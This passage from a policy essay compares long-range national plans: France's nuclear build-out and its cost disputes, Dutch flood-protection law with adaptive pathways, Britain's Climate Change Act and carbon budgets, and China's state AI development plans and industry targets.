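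| N4 | New French design | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–99 | 126 months |

France connected about 50 GW of nuclear capacity to the grid between 1980 and 1990. The average reactor took 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in a large American sample. EDF borrowed much of the money, and in the early 1980s its debt reached nearly twice its annual turnover. A private company would probably have had to stop well before that, but EDF was a state monopoly whose customers could not switch suppliers.

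### More reactors than France needed

In 1973 PEON forecast that France would use 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000. The actual figures were 300 and 430. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical account of the programme, calls the forecasting "dramatically faulty", though it adds that official experts in most Western countries made the same mistake. Demand growth was already slowing in the late 1970s, but EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year.

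François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate for president in 1981, promised to halt new orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. After he won, the debate lasted only two days, in parliament. His government cut the orders planned for 1982 and 1983 from nine reactors to six, and later reduced orders to about two a year. An internal review had concluded that France needed no new reactors to meet demand, but that some orders would help the industry keep its skills.

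The plan could respond to evidence, but this took most of a decade, and by then EDF had to find uses for the surplus. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output and encouraged electric heating, which went into two-thirds of new homes. It also adapted its reactors to follow demand through the day, which is technically impressive but leaves expensive equipment partly idle.

The programme did less to cut oil use, its original purpose, than nuclear power's share of electricity suggests. Reactors can replace oil in power stations, but they do little to replace it in cars and lorries. Grubler notes that in 2007 the French still used more oil per person than the Italians, who had no nuclear plants. The programme's greatest benefit today is probably low carbon emissions, which played no part in the 1974 decision.

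### The dispute over costs

For most of the programme's life, outsiders could not find out what the reactors had cost. The government first published figures in 2000, after the last reactor had joined the grid, and these covered only EDF's total construction spending for each year.

Grubler worked out the cost of successive reactors from these totals. He estimated how much capacity EDF had in effect built each year from the reactors' start and finish dates, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls. He then divided each year's spending by that capacity. For example, if EDF spent 30 billion francs in a year when it built the equivalent of 5 GW, the cost would be 6,000 francs per kilowatt. By this method, the cost adjusted for inflation rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 14,500 for the N4 reactors, a factor of roughly 3.5. The published version, *The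 costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls this "negative learning by doing", because costs went up as experience grew.

Grubler's method is least reliable for the end of the programme, where its result is most striking. By his measure, EDF was building only 0.1 to 0.2 GW a year after 1990. If each year's spending total included half a billion francs for other work, his estimate for the N4 reactors would be 2,500 to 5,000 francs per kilowatt too high.

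In 2012 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published what EDF had actually spent on its plants. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared this spending with Grubler's figures and found that his were about right for the early reactors and much too high for the late ones. Their 2015 summary put the cost increase between the first and last units at about 1.5 times.

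That number also depends on which plants one compares. In 2010 euros, the first plant, Fessenheim, cost €1.07 million per megawatt. Civaux and Chooz both have N4 reactors, but Civaux cost €1.37 million per megawatt and Chooz €2.06 million, so the cost rose by a factor of either 1.3 or 1.9. The two data sets may not cover the same costs either. Grubler's includes interest during construction. The audit office's figures per megawatt cover only construction and engineering, which came to about €80 billion for the fleet, while its total for building the 58 reactors is €96 billion. Interest adds more to the cost of a reactor that takes ten years to build than to one that takes five, so including it would make the increase steeper. Interest can't explain most of the gap between the two data sets, though, and the audit office's figures are the better guide because they record the cost of each plant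 directly.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, but the savings disappeared when it moved to a bigger or newer type. They had data on only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and building time all rose together, so their statistics can't separate the causes very well. But Grubler had also blamed EDF's weakening commitment to standard designs, so the two studies differ more on how much costs rose than on how to avoid the increase.

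They disagree about how much safety requirements raised costs. The audit office attributes much of the rise to stricter requirements, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Grubler thinks safety contributed little. In his view, EDF wanted larger units, the manufacturers wanted more French parts, and the CEA wanted to lead the world in technology. French data alone may never show which explanation is right, because the newer designs were also the safer ones. The French data also cannot show that nuclear power always becomes more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* points out that the main American and French studies together cover only 26 per cent of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

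### Superphénix

While EDF was copying an American reactor, it was also building a fast breeder, a type nobody had tried at full size. A fast breeder turns the kind of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly can't use into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it consumes. It needs a coolant that doesn't slow the neutrons, usually liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. French planners thought breeders were urgent because they expected to need so many reactors. Early on, EDF projected that France would use 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2000, generated by 80 pressurised water reactors and 20 breeders.

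In 1973 France completed a small breeder, the 0.25 GW Phénix, and ordered Superphénix, which was nearly five times as large. In 1987 Superphénix's operators discovered a major sodium leak in the tank used for moving fuel in and out. A design mistake made the tank impossible to repair, and engineers needed ten months to develop another way of loading the reactor. A long public inquiry followed, and Superphénix did not get a new operating licence until 1994. It restarted in 1996 and shut down for good at the end of that year. In 1997 Lionel Jospin, the new prime minister, announced that France was abandoning Superphénix, and the other planned breeders were dropped too. The audit office put the cost of Superphénix at €12 billion, an eighth of what France had paid for its whole fleet of 58 reactors.

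The organisations, engineers and source of funding were largely the same as for the successful programme. The main difference was that EDF had no working plant to copy, so it first encountered each fault on a full-sized reactor. The N4 series was an intermediate case, a new French version of a familiar kind of reactor. It worked in the end, after long delays and a serious leak in 1998, but France never sold one abroad. All nine reactors it had exported by then were the original 900-megawatt type.

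EDF's freedom from political interference had helped it build quickly, but it also made mistakes harder to stop. Mitterrand questioned the Superphénix breeder reactor in his 1981 campaign, then kept it once elected. By then, electricity demand was falling well behind the forecasts that had made breeders seem urgent, but no one had agreed beforehand to reconsider the decision if that happened. The government did not abandon Superphénix until ten years after the leak.

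### Losing the skill and trying to rebuild it

EDF ordered only two more reactors after 1986. It spread out the remaining work to keep its teams together, but this slowed construction, probably raised costs and could not keep people busy indefinitely. Framatome's successor received no new orders from 1992 until 2003, when it sold Finland a reactor of another new design, the EPR. EDF started building France's first EPR, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, in December 2007. Within months, the safety regulator stopped work for a few weeks over the quality of concrete, welding and steel framing.

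EDF had expected to spend €3.3 billion on the reactor. In January 2025 the audit office put the cost at €23.7 billion, according to Vos Actualités' *EPR2 : 20 Md€ manquants selon la Cour des comptes* (2026). Inflation explains part of the difference, but the overrun is still very large. The reactor reached full power in December 2025, 12 years late, as Delo's *EDF je evropsko jedrsko upanje* reports. The engineers who had built a reactor in little more than five years in the 1970s had retired, and a new generation had to learn on a harder design.

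Government policy had meanwhile turned against nuclear expansion and then back in favour of it. A 2015 law capped nuclear capacity at 63.2 GW, so EDF could open a new reactor only by closing an old one. The law also required nuclear's share of electricity to fall to 50 per cent, by a deadline eventually set at 2035. The cap lasted eight years, less time than it took to build a reactor at Chooz. Parliament repealed it and the 50 per cent target in June 2023, as Vibration's *Nucléaire : cette règle que la France a dû supprimer* (2026) recounts.

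President Emmanuel Macron had already announced six new reactors in February 2022, with an option for eight more. They will use the EPR2, a revised version of the Flamanville design. EDF is trying to return to its old method by building the six in identical pairs at three sites. It is negotiating a single civil works contract for all three sites, worth about €14 billion, so that builders can repeat the same methods from one pair to the next (Batiweb, *EPR2 : EDF négocie un contrat de génie civil de 14 Md€*). EDF prided itself on running its own sites in the 1970s, but it has now brought in outside project managers. Under a July 2026 agreement, the engineering company Technip Energies is placing its staff in key roles within EDF (Technip Energies, 2026).

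The programme is already behind schedule, although main construction has not begun. The first reactor, once due around 2035, is now expected to start in 2038. *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the estimated cost has risen from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, or €84 billion in 2025 prices. However, *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) reports that a review delivered in October by the former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group found the project on the right track.

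Money is also harder to arrange than it was for Messmer. The state will lend 60 per cent of the cost on favourable terms and guarantee EDF a price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour. But EDF has to pay its share from what its existing reactors earn, and the audit office thinks it will struggle if the market price stays below €70. Prices for delivery over the next few years are between €50 and €60, partly because of new wind and solar power. The European Commission has been investigating since April whether the support breaks state aid rules. La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026) reports that the Commission wants more power lines to neighbouring countries and some of the output sold to other companies.

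The demand forecasts also look like the earlier ones. At a parliamentary hearing on 2 December 2026, the official in charge of the revival said he expected French electricity consumption to reach about 800 TWh by 2050. LCP's *Stratégique pour le pays* also quotes his estimate that 400 TWh would be about 90 per cent of consumption in 2025, which puts that year's total near 445 TWh. Consumption has therefore hardly grown since 2000. His forecast may still be right, since cars and heating are moving to electricity. But the Institut Avant-garde (2026) points out that demand rose almost by itself in the 1980s, whereas this time the government will have to bring about the growth. The grid operator's updated study of France's electricity needs was originally due before EDF's final investment decision, but critics of the programme complain in an open letter, reprinted in TV BUS's *Relanzamiento de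 la energía nuclear*, that the operator will now publish it only afterwards.

That decision should come within days, and Macron has said he will announce the eight further reactors on 8 December. His term ends in 2027, but nearly all the candidates to succeed him favour new reactors, according to Hür Haber's *Macron 8 yeni nükleer reaktör inşa edeceklerini duyurdu* (2026). One of Macron's arguments for the eight is that AI will need the electricity. But according to Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : Macron s’apprête à officialiser la construction de 8 EPR2 supplémentaires*, they would start up after 2040 at the earliest, while the International Energy Agency thinks the world's data centres could more than double their power use between 2024 and 2035.

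## Two laws that bind later governments: Dutch flood protection and British carbon budgets

The Messmer plan lasted because a small group of French officials agreed with one another and EDF could keep borrowing, though no law bound later governments to it. The Netherlands and Britain have tried to make long plans last by passing laws. The Dutch Delta Act, in force since 2012, sets money aside for flood protection and sets a timetable for reconsidering how to spend it. The British Climate Change Act of 2008 sets legal limits on greenhouse gas emissions decades ahead. Both laws have outlived several governments, but the British Conservatives, who tightened the Climate Change Act in 2019, now promise to repeal it.

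### The flood of 1953 and the Delta Works

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm breached the dikes of the south-western Netherlands, and 1,836 people died. Within three weeks the government appointed a committee, which proposed damming most of the estuaries between Rotterdam and the Belgian border. This would shorten the coast that dikes had to protect by about 700 kilometres. Parliament made the plan law in 1958.

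The Dutch could move quickly because state engineers had been studying such dams for years. *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of a six-year government research programme on sea-level rise (Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging), gives this explanation both for 1953 and for the response to threatened river floods in the 1990s. French officials similarly had a reactor programme ready when oil prices soared.

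The committee also had to decide how much safety to pay for. The mathematician David van Dantzig added the cost of raising a dike to the damage expected from the floods that would still get over it, and looked for the height that made the total lowest. For the crowded west, the committee chose defences against a sea level expected once in 10,000 years.

Construction took more than four decades. FreestampMagazine's *Deltawerken* dates the first barrier, on the Hollandse IJssel, to 1954–58 and the last, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, to 1991–97. Halfway through, the government redesigned the largest of the works. The 1958 law provided for a solid dam across the nine-kilometre mouth of the Eastern Scheldt, which would have turned a tidal inlet into a still lake and ended its mussel and oyster fishing. By the early 1970s engineers had closed about five of the nine kilometres, but fishermen,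 biologists and a new environmental movement opposed the dam.

A new government took office in 1973 and a year later chose a different design for the remaining gap, a barrier with steel gates that stay open in normal weather and close in a storm. The dam would still go ahead unless the engineers could show that the barrier was feasible, that its cost was acceptable and that they could finish it by 1985. Parliament agreed in 1976. The barrier opened in 1986, eight years after the dam was due, and cost far more than the dam would have.

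The engineers could change the design so late because the law's purpose was a level of safety, and a dam was only one way to reach it. MITI could not do the same in Japan because its goal was the machine itself. But nobody had scheduled a review of the Eastern Scheldt design. Protests and an election led to the change, and if the protests had started five years later, the dam might already have closed off the estuary.

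### What the Delta Act added

Until this century, the Dutch mostly made flood policy in response to floods. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces the present system to 2007, when the government set up a second Delta Commission to prevent future disasters. The commission's advice led to the Delta Act.

The act created the post of delta commissioner, a government official who draws up a national Delta Programme with the ministries, provinces, municipalities and water boards. The water boards are regional authorities that manage dikes and ditches and raise their own taxes. Every September the minister must send the programme to parliament with the budget, and the cabinet must explain how it will respond to the commissioner's advice. It may reject the advice, but must do so publicly. Its draft reply in 2025 endorsed the commissioner's recommendations.

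The main decisions and regional strategies get a more thorough review every six years. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, the review is meant to find out whether the programme is on schedule and whether it needs to change course. The results of the first review appeared in the programme for 2021 and those of the second in the programme for 2027.

The money is in a separate Delta Fund, which ministers can't spend on roads or schools. According to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*, the fund has €28 billion available until 2050, a little over €1 billion a year. The planned work will cost about €40 billion, so the fund is €12 billion short. The government has also withheld adjustments for inflation and moved payments from one year to another. A finance minister can therefore let the fund's value shrink without taking anything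 out.

The law also sets a standard for people's safety. Older rules set a yearly probability of reaching the critical water level for each ring of dikes, such as 1 in 1,250, which amounts to a chance of about 6 per cent over an 80-year life. Since 2017 the standard has started from the risk to people. By 2050, nobody living behind a dike should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000, and stricter rules apply where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. About 1,400 kilometres of dikes still need strengthening by then. A minister who wants to spend less on dikes has to miss a published standard or ask parliament to change it.

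### Adaptive pathways

The rate of sea level rise is uncertain. In Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's low scenario, the sea off the Dutch coast will be about half a metre higher in 2100 than around 2000. In its high scenario, the sea will be about one metre higher, and the rise could reach two metres if the Antarctic ice sheet becomes unstable. Building defences for two metres now would probably waste a great deal of money. But the works that followed the 1953 flood took about half a century, as ClimateChangePost points out, so a government that waits for certainty could start too late.

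The method that Haasnoot and colleagues propose is a form of adaptive planning, in which planners choose the first steps now and fix in advance which signals would change the course. They set it out in more detail than this, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Define success in measurable terms and list the measures that could achieve it. For the Rhine delta, success meant no floods for a hundred years, enough fresh water with a shortage no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature.
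2. Find each measure's tipping point, which is the condition under which it no longer meets the goal. For flood defences this is usually a sea level. Climate scenarios then turn the level into a range of dates, which only has to be roughly right, such as 50 years from now, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60.
3. Draw a map of the possible switches. It looks like a metro map, on which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the transfer stations show which measures can take over.
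4. Compare the routes by cost and side effects, and choose first steps that keep the good ones open. Decide what to monitor, and at what value (the trigger) the next step begins.

In the illustrative map, current policy begins to fail after four years, and planners can replace it with one of four measures. Two of them last the full century. A third works for only about five years, after which planners have to switch again. The fourth lasts a century except under one unfavourable climate scenario. A government might reasonably choose the fourth measure if it is cheap, as long as the government can still switch to another later.

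Switching is not always possible, as their case study of the IJsselmeer shows. This large lake stores fresh water for much of the country and drains by gravity through sluices in the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates it from the sea. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing arrangements would meet the goals for about 30 years, and that improvements could add another ten. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or keep the lake at its current level with very large pumps. A higher lake would also store more water for dry summers, and pumping would rule that out, so the decision about flooding would partly settle a separate argument about water for farmers.

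The Dutch government has since built its own research around tipping points. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, explains that the researchers tested fixed rises of between half a metre and five metres, whatever the year in which they might occur. They chose this approach in 2019 because climate scientists regularly update their scenarios. A new scenario changes the expected dates, but the engineering results remain valid. The letter gives these levels:

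| Rise in sea level | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Drainage at IJmuiden, west of Amsterdam, depends entirely on pumps |
| 0.6 m | Storm surge barriers have to close more often |
| 0.8–1.0 m | Drainage through the Afsluitdijk depends entirely on pumps |
| 1.5 m | The same happens at the Krammer locks in the south-west |
| About 2.5 m | The same happens at Bath, near the Belgian border |
| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood protection is still technically workable up to here |

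A planner also needs to know when to decide, which depends on how long the work takes. The sea level at which to decide is

decision level = tipping point − (rate of rise × years needed to plan and build).

This example assumes that the Afsluitdijk's tipping point is 0.8 metres of sea level rise and that the pumps take 20 years to plan and build. In the high scenario, the sea rises half a metre by about 2070 and one metre by about 2100, or roughly 17 millimetres a year between those dates. It would reach 0.8 metres around 2088, so the government would have to decide by 2068, when the rise would be about 0.47 metres. In the low scenario, the sea rises half a metre by about 2100 and one metre by about 2200, or 5 millimetres a year between those dates. It would reach 0.8 metres around 2160, so the government could wait until 2140 to decide, when the rise would be 0.7 metres.

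The two decision dates are 72 years apart, so tide gauges are a better guide than a date fixed today. When the sea has risen 0.47 metres, planners can check how fast it is rising. If the rate is 17 millimetres a year, they need to order the pumps, but if it is 5 millimetres, they have another 46 years. Until they order the pumps, they can keep the land for them free and go on measuring, both of which are cheap.

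Ageing structures may force some of these decisions before sea-level rise does. The drainage works at IJmuiden and the sluices in the Afsluitdijk are at or near the end of their technical lives. The ministry also expects the Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers to wear out and need replacing between 2070 and 2100, when the sea may be about 70 centimetres higher. Each replacement lets planners switch to another route without scrapping something that still works.

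There is little proof that adaptive pathways lead to better results than ordinary planning. Haasnoot and colleagues made many simplifying assumptions and call their case an illustration and a first tentative test. They also quote an older warning that following a single plan over time can't prove a planning method, because there is no rival plan to compare it with. The Netherlands will continue to have this problem because it can't follow two plans on the same coast at once.

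Keeping options open also has drawbacks, mostly for people outside the water ministry. Nobody can build houses on land kept free for a wider dike. In the letter, the minister concedes that housing and other land uses need clarity about how much space the water system will take. Without it, people will build according to what they expect the state to do, as they did in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Ministers may also use flexibility as an excuse for delay. To reduce this risk, the ministry has had official pathways drawn up with dates for the decisions, and ENW's *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026) gives the advice of a network of flood experts on those dates.

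### The 2026 review

Work on the second six-yearly review began in mid-2023, according to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*. Co Verdaas, the delta commissioner, presented the review on 7 September 2026 and told the government to at least double its spending on water. The country now spends just over €11 billion a year on water, or about 1 per cent of national income, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). Most of that money comes from outside the Delta Fund.

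Verdaas wants new pumps at IJmuiden, for about €2 billion, and later at the Afsluitdijk. He also wants the IJsselmeer to hold more water, and the government to start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier. But he no longer thinks engineering will be enough. Farmers in some coastal areas may have to grow different crops as the water gets saltier, and households should expect flooded cellars more often. The Rhine had just fallen to its lowest level in 80 years, and the government had formally declared a water shortage.

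The Dutch have been better at revising their plan than at carrying it out. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) reports that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures planned for 2015 to 2021 ran late. Those for the main rivers and lakes were three years late on average. The measures cost €513 million, 40 per cent more than budgeted. A project concerning the water level in the IJsselmeer, the lake in Haasnoot and colleagues' case study, ran five years late. The auditors also blame the minister for giving too little direction.

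In 2025, two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers did not meet the legal requirements, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen*. The Maeslant barrier, for example, is allowed to fail no more than once in a hundred closures, and its control software needs replacing. The infrastructure ministry has cancelled many new construction projects to pay for overdue maintenance. The legal standard was useful because engineers measured the barriers against it and published the result, but it can't guarantee the technicians or spare parts needed to meet it.

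### Britain's Climate Change Act

The British law sets emissions targets and leaves each government to find the money to meet them. Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* describes its three main parts: a legally binding target for 2050, a series of five-year carbon budgets, and an independent committee that advises on the budgets and reports on progress every year. The original target was to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels. The House of Commons passed the bill at its final stage in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

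A carbon budget limits the greenhouse gases the UK may emit over five years, so lower emissions in one year can offset higher emissions during a cold winter in another. The government sets each budget about twelve years before it begins. In June 2026 it proposed the seventh budget, which would limit emissions in 2038 to 2042 to about 87 per cent below 1990 levels. *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*, from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, gives the reasons.

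Companies can plan power stations over twelve years, but that is longer than two full parliaments, so the ministers who set a budget will rarely be the ones who have to meet it. This makes it easy for them to set ambitious budgets and leave the work to their successors. To counter this, the act requires the ministers in office to prepare policies that will meet the budgets already set, and to report those policies to parliament. They must also respond to the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report, and explain why if they set a budget at a different level from the one it recommended.

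Ministers can change the long-term target and the budgets, but only after taking the committee's advice and only if circumstances have changed in ways the act describes. This power made it easy to raise the target. In 2019 the committee advised the government to aim for net zero by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country still emits. Theresa May's Conservative government changed "80%" to "100%" by a short order, and the Commons approved it without a vote after a 90-minute debate.

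Loosening a budget has proved harder. When the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 adopted the fourth budget, ministers who disliked it secured a promise to review it later. The committee found no change in circumstances that would justify a weaker budget, and in 2014 the government left it alone. The law worked as a commitment device should, because the budget's opponents got their review but lacked the evidence they needed to weaken the budget.

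### What the act has achieved

Britain met its first three carbon budgets. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, writes in the opinion piece *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that emissions have fallen by almost 42 per cent since the act became law. It is harder to determine how much of the fall is due to the act, because the recession after 2008 helped Britain meet the first budget, the pandemic helped it meet the third, and a separate tax on carbon made coal power unprofitable.

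The strongest evidence of the act's influence comes from electricity. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) note that earlier studies credit it with speeding up the move away from fossil fuels in power generation. The committee's recommendations did much to shape a 2013 electricity market reform, which offered long-term contracts at guaranteed prices to companies that build wind farms and other low-carbon plants. Emissions from homes, transport and farming have fallen much less. The state can sign contracts with the few dozen companies that build power stations, but millions of households decide separately when to replace a boiler.

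Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, interviewed experts on the act about its effects. Most thought it had changed the institutions and procedures the government uses to deal with climate change, and that policy had become better informed and more forward-looking. They also felt it had set a clear long-term direction. But they disagreed about whether it gave businesses enough certainty, and whether it protected climate policy from politicians who wanted to weaken it.

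The insiders interviewed may overrate a law they helped to run, but their disagreement fits what happened. In 2015 the government cancelled a £1 billion competition to capture carbon from power stations, and in 2023 it postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. Neither decision changed the 2050 target. The act makes it awkward for ministers to abandon the target, but they can drop almost any of the policies meant to reach it.

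Nearly 60 countries now have framework laws on climate change. LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), based on 73 interviews about Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, concludes that these laws deliver several of their expected benefits. They can also be easy to weaken. Germany's law originally set yearly limits for each sector of the economy, and the transport ministry kept missing its own. In 2024 parliament relaxed the law so that other sectors could make up the difference.

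### Plans in court

Because the duty to plan is a legal one, campaigners can ask a judge whether the government has fulfilled it. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project did so after ministers published a net zero strategy in 2021. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the strategy unlawful because the minister had approved it without knowing how much each policy was supposed to contribute, and because the version published for parliament didn't mention the shortfall.

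The government produced a more detailed plan in March 2023, and the same groups challenged it in court and won again in May 2024. This time the minister had assumed that every policy would work in full, without enough information from officials about the risk that some would fail. A new Labour government published the replacement plan in October 2025.

In both cases the court ordered the government to produce a better plan, but it didn't order ministers to insulate houses or build anything, and nobody paid a fine. The rulings were still useful because they forced the government to show its calculations and admit that some policies might fail. DARPA's managers never had to do that when they promised thinking machines. Britain has not yet missed a carbon budget, so there is no precedent for how a court would respond to a missed one.

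### The promise to repeal

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said her party would repeal the act if it won a majority at the next general election. The pledge ended 17 years of agreement between the main parties. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, disputes her reasons. He works at the same institute of the London School of Economics as Averchenkova and colleagues did when they studied the act, so much of the published defence of the law comes from one institute.

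The act is still in force. The Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by a comfortable majority in June 2026, although the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*). Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose repealing the act on 2 September, in a slot that lets backbenchers introduce a bill (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). According to Heylings, he also wanted to abolish the Climate Change Committee. The night before, news came that the party had dropped the motion. Heylings suggests the reason may have been procedural, because Bowie had just become the party's energy spokesman and was no longer a backbencher.

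Bills of this kind seldom become law, so dropping one is weak evidence of the party's position, and Bowie's promotion is a better sign of it. The next election must be held by August 2029, and a government with a majority could then repeal the act like any other.

### Binding money and binding targets

The Dutch parliament could also repeal the Delta Act by an ordinary majority. Neither law has constitutional protection, so both rely on making a retreat visible and embarrassing. A Dutch government that wants to spend less on flood protection has to cut a named fund and publish the fund's budget together with the commissioner's programme. A British government can keep its target and underfund the policies needed to meet it, but then the committee will report the gap and campaigners may sue.

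A protected fund is better at keeping work going because it pays the contractors, while a legal target makes it easier to spot a plan that won't meet it. The Dutch have some of both, since their safety standard is also a target, and this is probably why the barriers' failings were found so quickly. The Dutch state and water boards also own most of what they need to change, including the dikes, sluices and barriers, whereas the British government has to persuade or compel private owners of cars, boilers and factories.

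Politics may explain the difference in durability better than the wording of the laws does. People who live below sea level benefit directly from their own dikes. Britain pays for its emission cuts at home, but the climate benefit is spread over the whole world and depends on what other countries do. In 2024 and 2025 the largest party in the Dutch coalition, the PVV, wanted to scrap the country's climate law but supported raising the dikes. No party seeking to abolish flood protection has ever challenged the Delta Act, so its survival is weaker evidence for its design than it appears. The Climate Change Act has passed a harder test by surviving years when ministers had lost interest, but it may not survive a government elected to repeal it.

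Both laws also benefit from dealing with slow change. Even at 17 millimetres a year, the sea would rise by only about 10 centimetres between one Dutch review and the next. Britain publishes its emissions every year, so the committee can see that a policy is failing well before the budget period ends. A centimetre of sea level or a tonne of carbon dioxide will also mean the same in 2050 as it does now, whereas measures of AI are much less stable.

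## China's AI plans for 2030 and 2035

China's government has had a long-range plan for AI since July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In August 2025 it added targets for spreading AI through the economy and a further stage that ends in 2035. No election can interrupt these plans, and Xi Jinping has led the country since before the government wrote them. Officials report that the AI industry passed its 2030 target five years early, but it is often unclear what the official figures measure. The plans have not given China control of the advanced chips its AI companies need.

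### How a Chinese plan works

The central government sets broad goals, and ministries, provinces and cities turn them into tasks. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for carrying it out, and the plan called for annual assessments, an interim evaluation and adjustments as the technology changed. In December the industry ministry issued a three-year plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* describes as more immediate guidance with some concrete measures of progress.

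Local governments then wrote their own versions. For example, the Jiangsu Economic and Information Technology Commission's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018) implements both national plans in a wealthy coastal province. In southern China, the Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市人工智能产业链高质量发展三年行动计划（2021—2023年）* set targets of 10 AI industrial parks, 100 demonstration projects and about 1,000 AI companies by 2023.

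Local leaders have a personal reason to take part, because the Communist Party appoints and promotes them and their superiors judge them partly by whether they meet targets. A target in a national plan can therefore work as an instruction even if no law enforces it. It can also lead officials to build things nobody needs. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centres to hit their targets, often ignoring whether the local grid could supply the power or whether anyone would use the computers.

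The state also provides money and places to experiment. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, lists a 60 billion yuan venture fund for AI in January 2025 and plans in March for a 1 trillion yuan fund for advanced technology. After 2017 the government set up pilot zones for using AI in hospitals, schools and transport, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Integration with Real Economy Fast Tracked* (2022). It has since added more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can test AI before they install it. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes one in the eastern city of Jinan. Inspur Yunzhou, which runs an internet platform for industry, is building the base to improve industrial software and plans 20 demonstrations that other factories could copy.

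### The 2017 plan and its industry targets

The 2017 plan set out three steps. China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It is hard to say when a country has become that, but the plan also set targets for the value of the industry, which officials could report as a single number:

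| Year | Target for the core AI industry | Target including related industries | Official result for the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion | 51 billion at the end of 2019 |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | Over 400 billion by June 2022, over 1.2 trillion in 2025 |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Passed in 2025 |

The 2019 figure comes from Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020), which also reports more than 2,600 AI companies. The industry would have had to triple in a year to meet the 2020 target. By June 2022 it had grown about eightfold, according to the minister quoted in Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022), but there were only a few hundred more companies. The average per company therefore rose from about 20 million yuan to 133 million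 in two and a half years. Some of that growth was surely real, but such a jump suggests that officials had also begun to count more activities as AI.

Later figures raise the same suspicion. Global Times reported that a Chinese research centre had expected the core industry to exceed 600 billion yuan in 2026. The industry minister then announced twice that amount for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Shanghai alone claims an AI industry of more than 550 billion yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That would be 46 per cent of the national total, although Beijing had 29 per cent of the country's AI companies in 2022. Shanghai probably uses a broader definition than the ministry.

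Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) shows that a research institute under the industry ministry published the 1.2 trillion yuan estimate three months before the minister announced it. So the ministry responsible for the industry's growth also supervises the institute that measures it. Britain, by contrast, gave the job of measuring progress against its carbon budgets to a committee outside the government.

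The plan was less accurate about how the technology would develop. It listed five research directions, including "swarm intelligence" and "hybrid" systems that combine people with machines, but the big advance of the following years was the large language model. The state's AI research programme followed the same five directions in its 2020 call for projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*. The first topic in the call was neural networks modelled on the brain, with at least a million artificial neurons. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in the same year.

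This mistake harmed China less than the choice of logic programming had harmed Japan, because the 2017 plan let companies choose their own technical approach. They could therefore switch to language models when those began to work.

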